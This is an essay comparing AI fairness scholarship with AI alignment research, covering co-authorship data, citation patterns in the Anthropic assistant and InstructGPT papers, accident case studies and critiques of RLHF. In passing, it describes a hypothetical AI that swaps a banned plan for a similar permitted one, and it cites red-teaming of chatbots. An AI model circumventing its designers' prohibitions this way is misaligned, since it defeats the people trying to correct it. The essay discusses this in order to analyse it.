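Alignment writers do ask whether anyone should build these systems. Remmelt wanted to restrict the companies, and a commenter on Vaintrob's post called for a moratorium on AGI, arguing that safety teams had placated the people who should have opposed it. Another forum commenter observed that effective altruists do not found virology companies to handle dangerous viruses more carefully than their competitors, and wondered why so many do something similar with AI. These critics usually object because nobody knows how to control such a system, whereas opponents of police face recognition object even to a system that works exactly as the police intend.

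Most of this writing is about harm to humanity as a whole. Remmelt is an exception and lists present harms, including the underpayment of data workers in poorer countries, the copying of artists' and writers' work without permission, and pollution from computer hardware. Part of the list's purpose, though, is to help lawsuits slow AI companies down before they become too powerful to stop.

Alignment researchers gave the least attention to who defines harm. In Arbital's story, the programmers forbid the AI to drug people against their will, then adjust the ban so that the AI won't try to close at least the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. Patients, doctors and courts have long argued over when hospitals may medicate someone by force, but here the programmers settle it in passing. The story only illustrates a technical problem, but in it "undesirable" means whatever the programmers dislike.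 Christiano similarly described training an AI by how much "we" expect to like the consequences of its actions, without saying who "we" are.

The table pairs each fairness critique with the closest argument from alignment writers.

| Fairness critique | Nearest alignment counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg, 2019: debiased vectors keep associations that a program can use | Arbital, 2015: an AI replaces a banned plan with a similar one | Word vectors do not search for a way around the fix |
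| Powles and Nissenbaum, 2018: repairing bias can help perfect a surveillance system | Habryka, 2023: RLHF made chatbots fit to sell | Habryka counts the cost in weeks of faster AI progress, not in harm to particular groups |
| Selbst and colleagues, 2019: fairness belongs to a whole social system | *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, 2024: no technical advance is safe in itself | Selbst and colleagues give the people affected a say in what counts as fair |
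| Selbst and colleagues, 2019: the best remedy may not involve technology | Remmelt, 2024: safety researchers should not help leading companies expand | Remmelt's objection rests largely on loss of control |
| Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019: a company can make an unfair model look fair | Scholl, 2022, and Vaintrob, 2023: companies and projects can pose as safe | Fairwashing usually concerns one model and a measurable claim, while people disagree about what safety requires |
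| Blodgett and colleagues, 2020: papers on bias should explain what is harmful, to whom and why | X-Risk Sheets, 2022: papers on safety should explain how they reduce existential risk | The sheets decide in advance which harm matters |

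## Did alignment researchers read the fairness scholars?

Some alignment researchers did read the fairness scholars. While OpenAI was developing the kind of training it later used for ChatGPT, its researchers discussed their approach with Su Lin Blodgett, whose survey is the best-known critique of debiasing in language technology. But AI safety and AI ethics researchers have written far fewer papers together than would be expected by chance. The similar arguments in the previous section don't show who read whom, because two groups can reach the same objection separately. Co-authorship records, reference lists and acknowledgements are better evidence, though each has gaps.

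### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

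Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that person's papers. They then dropped everyone with a single paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had co-written a paper.

They found that 83.1% of the links stayed within one community. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link across the divide lowers both groups' shares but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links among safety researchers, the percentages imply about 77 among ethics researchers and 36 between the groups:

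(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 0.831.

If the same people had chosen the same number of partners without regard to field, only about half of the links would have stayed within a community, so the separation is large.

But this calculation allows for only two groups, and 51% of the authors with two or more papers were in a third, mixed group. The published percentages match the calculation to the decimal, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving out the links would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. Assigning the authors to sides would count some links between people who work on both subjects as evidence of separation.

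Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Similarly, in their detailed results, the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Any two groups in this network would depend on much the same few people, so the result reflects how AI research works in general more than anything specific to safety and ethics.

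The distances between researchers are ambiguous too. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were even further from one another than from safety researchers.

The study's keywords are a more serious problem. "Debiasing" is an ethics keyword, so the study puts an engineer who removes gender from word vectors in the same community as the fairness scholars who objected to the practice. "Human feedback" and "interpretability" are safety keywords, so researchers who work on them count as part of the safety community whatever their motive. The study therefore measures the distance between researchers working on two broad sets of subjects, and fairness scholars are only part of one group.

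It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. And people can read each other's papers without writing one together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. They preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but citations are more direct evidence of who read whom.

### What two reference lists contain

Two early papers on training assistants allow a small check. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

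The table shows whether they cited four critical works. Earlier sections discussed three of them. The fourth is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors warned about the risks of ever larger language models.

| Critical work | Askell and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg, 2019 | Not cited | Not cited |
| Selbst and colleagues, 2019 | Not cited | Not cited |
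| Blodgett and colleagues, 2020 | Not cited | Cited for the point that well-meant changes to a model can have side effects |
| Bender and co-authors, 2021 | Not cited | Cited as one of several works that document false, biased or toxic output and other risks |

Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may cite a paper after studying it closely or only glancing at the abstract. Ouyang and colleagues cited Blodgett's survey for a minor point rather than its main criticism, that researchers did not explain what harm they meant. The acknowledgements are stronger evidence, because there the team thanks Blodgett and Kate Crawford, another prominent critic of the AI industry, among others, for discussions and feedback on its approach.

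The paper also discusses the critics' concerns at some length in a section called "Who are we aligning to?". About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the demonstrations and ratings. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the contractors could not see where an answer would appear. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

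Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of values. They suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text affects that group most. They also listed uses for which language models need great care or may be unsuitable, including law enforcement and deciding who gets credit, a job or housing. Paul Christiano left "we" undefined elsewhere, but he co-wrote this paper, in which he and his colleagues asked who "we" were.

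The InstructGPT researchers wrote much more about the problem than they did to address it. To save money, they had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases, so they could not see where others would have disagreed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. When asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions.

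Askell and colleagues cite none of the four works, but they clearly knew of some of the criticism. They reply to unnamed people who think alignment "distracts from work on more pressing issues", and agree that researchers should take the effects of current models seriously. Their warning that progress on alignment could become "an excuse for carelessness" is close to the legitimacy argument. They also recognise that choosing who gives feedback has broad implications.

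The alignment researchers may have learned these objections from fairness scholars or thought of them independently. In one case the source appears to be their own field, since they cite other safety researchers when they recommend placing an AI in a larger system that limits the harm it can do if it is not fully aligned. On the question of whose values a model should follow, both teams cite a 2020 article by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind.

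Neither team cites Gonen and Goldberg, understandably, since neither was editing word vectors. But Ouyang and colleagues list projection and changes to word embeddings as ways to reduce bias, without mentioning that biased associations can survive them. The failure to cite Selbst and colleagues matters more, because their abstraction traps apply to a chatbot as much as to a résumé filter.

### Concrete problems and real accidents

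A few critics applied the fairness critique to AI safety before ChatGPT, so alignment researchers did not have to work out the connection themselves. One of the papers they criticized was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors. It classified possible accidents by where in the technical design process something had gone wrong.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with real events. They seem to have written this workshop paper around 2020, since its latest references are from that year. Deborah Raji had also co-written the second audit of face software, and Roel Dobbe later became a critic of the International AI Safety Report.

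Their main case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman on 18 March 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The software had not identified her, and the operator, who should have stepped in, had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Alignment researchers had a name for something similar, "absent supervision", and a designer might respond by planning for an inattentive operator.

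But Uber's managers could already review operators' behavior afterwards and warn inattentive ones, and they rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board found an "inadequate safety culture" at the company, and Raji and Dobbe treat this as the real cause. They argue that a test car is on the road because its software still makes mistakes, so the important question is whether the people around it use the safeguards.

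Better software would also have saved the woman's life, so technical work was relevant. But the case shows that a list of technical problems can leave out the easiest remedy, which here was for managers to do the checks they were already able to do.

A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 followed a similar pattern. The Autopilot system had what alignment researchers call "safe interruptibility", meaning that the driver could override it, but the driver had come to rely on it too much and did not react. In a third case, a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of the system, so it was trained on guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients.

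Raji and Dobbe conclude that the people a system affects should help set its safety requirements and have a real way to object. They chose their cases by hand, so the paper cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. It is also uncertain how many alignment researchers saw it before 2024.

### The traps and the hard choices

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied the five abstraction traps to AI safety, fair machine learning and research on robots and other machines that work around people. They argued that each field formed around a different fear (extinction, inequality and accidents, respectively) and developed mathematics to address it. In their view, all three fields considered more of the context around a system than ordinary engineering does, but still not enough.

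They wrote that AI safety considers ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". In their example, researchers model how self-driving cars affect traffic and roads, but seldom ask whether cars should remain the main way of getting around. This is a fair criticism of transport research but a weak one of AI safety, because most of the people who feared extinction did not work on cars. The paper gives no detailed example of an alignment method that fell into a trap.

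Its remedy was to change how universities train graduate students. They would work with real clients in supervised clinics, as medical and law students do, and learn about a social problem before turning it into mathematics. That might change a field over a decade, but it gave alignment researchers little they could try immediately.

One of these critics, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a leading alignment centre, and co-wrote the most developed of the critiques, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021). *Hard Choices* distinguishes two reasons why a machine may fail to identify what people want. The first is normative uncertainty, where a right answer exists but the machine has not yet learned it. The second is normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard, so there is nothing to learn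 yet.

The earlier example of a user who asks how many painkillers would be dangerous shows the difference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a plain answer and 40% prefer a refusal. By the usual formula, a reward model would score the plain answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A million more ratings would make that estimate more precise, but would not be a reason to override the 40%. Since training favours the higher score, the chatbot might give the plain answer almost every time.

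Dobbe and colleagues thought that much alignment research treated indeterminacy as uncertainty. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn them mainly from behaviour. They think developers should instead give the people affected ways to object and to reopen the decision. They argue that "deliberation should be the goal of AI Safety", not merely a means to safety.

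They also criticized fairness researchers. They wrote that mathematical measures of fairness leave the political choice to somebody else, and they considered it an open question whether refusing a technology such as face recognition can by itself lead to a fairer society. Their own framework has a similar gap, since it calls for developers to listen to objections at every stage of design but includes no way to decide when two groups still disagree after everyone has spoken.

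### What reached the alignment literature

Some of this work reached alignment researchers, partly through Gilbert. He co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey by more than 30 researchers, many of them from alignment groups. They thanked Nathan Lambert, who had worked with Gilbert on the paper about the traps, for his feedback.

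The survey separates problems that better methods could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that they could not. One problem it calls fundamental is that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". Casper and colleagues report that raters in three well-known projects agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Developers usually treat this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail and smaller groups may be disadvantaged. The survey cites *Hard Choices* for the claim that no method can align one system with groups whose views conflict, and again where it urges researchers to address who controls AI.

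It also proposed that companies disclose how they had chosen and trained their raters, and whether their reward model treated disagreement among raters as noise, so that an auditor could check part of the critique. Casper and colleagues added concerns about the workers, noting that OpenAI had paid people in Kenya less than $2 an hour for distressing work.

Casper and colleagues largely left out the idea that deliberation should be the goal of safety. They instead recommended studying RLHF with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They did observe that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone, yet people tend to accept them more readily than less democratic systems. The fairness critique reached them mainly through Gilbert's circle, since they don't cite Blodgett and colleagues, Gonen and Goldberg, or Bender and co-authors.

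### Why was there so little contact?

Part of the explanation is that the two fields met separately. According to Andrus and colleagues, AI safety still had no conference of its own in 2021, only workshops at larger events and talks at AI safety laboratories. Fairness researchers had the conference now called FAccT, where computer scientists met lawyers and social scientists. Andrus and colleagues thought that fair machine learning engaged actively with its social critics, and this shared conference may be one reason.

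But researchers can read papers from conferences they don't attend. Bender and co-authors published theirs at FAccT, and Ouyang and colleagues cited it within about a year. Separate conferences are a better explanation for why researchers in the two fields seldom write together than for why someone had not read a freely available paper.

A dispute over priorities also kept the groups apart. Many critics hold that work on extinction takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because equality has to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers. An alignment researcher who is repeatedly told that the whole field is a distraction may stop reading the critics. But Askell and colleagues answered this charge in their introduction, so the dispute also brought some criticism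 to alignment researchers' attention. Nobody has measured which effect was stronger.

Engineers may be most convinced by the explanation that they could not turn the advice into experiments. Roytburg and Miller note that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to guide how a model is trained. Harmful output is easier to study. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 38,961 attempts to provoke it to show that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, while three other types did not. There is no comparable measurement for the objection that a company should not have built the model.

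The two reference lists do not fit this explanation well. Of the four critical works, Gonen and Goldberg's has the easiest experiment to repeat, yet neither team cited it. Blodgett and colleagues' advice is much harder to test, yet OpenAI's researchers asked Blodgett for comments. Two papers are too few to refute the explanation, and it may still account for what OpenAI's team did after hearing those comments.

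Another, plainer reason is cost. An experiment in which several people judge every comparison is easy to design, and Ouyang and colleagues knew it would show where people disagreed. They say they decided against it for most of their data because it was expensive. If other teams made similar choices, part of the gap comes from what developers were willing to pay for, and reading more fairness scholarship would not have closed that part.

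### Did fairness scholars read alignment research?

The critics who wrote about AI safety had read some of its literature. Raji and Dobbe use the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* and of later work on safe interruption. Andrus and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares, and *Hard Choices* discusses Russell's programme in detail. But Dobbe co-wrote two of these three papers and Gilbert co-wrote two, so the papers are weak evidence of what fairness scholars in general had read.

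The fairness scholars also read alignment research selectively. They concentrated on research agendas, books and formal models, and Andrus and colleagues hoped the field would move on from "narrowly-framed thought experiments about paperclip-maximizing robots". Yudkowsky's argument that patches fail because a machine finds the nearest permitted alternative had been online since 2015, and the scholars could have cited it as support from inside the field they were criticising.

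Their picture of alignment research also became outdated quickly. *Hard Choices* describes a field which assumes that human preferences can be specified precisely and that machines can discover them. That fits Russell's programme better than the work of the companies that soon built chatbots. Six months later, Askell and colleagues wrote that a single AI very probably cannot be fully aligned with any two people, because their wishes will conflict. Ouyang and colleagues called it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. Both teams still trained their models on the judgements of people they had hired.
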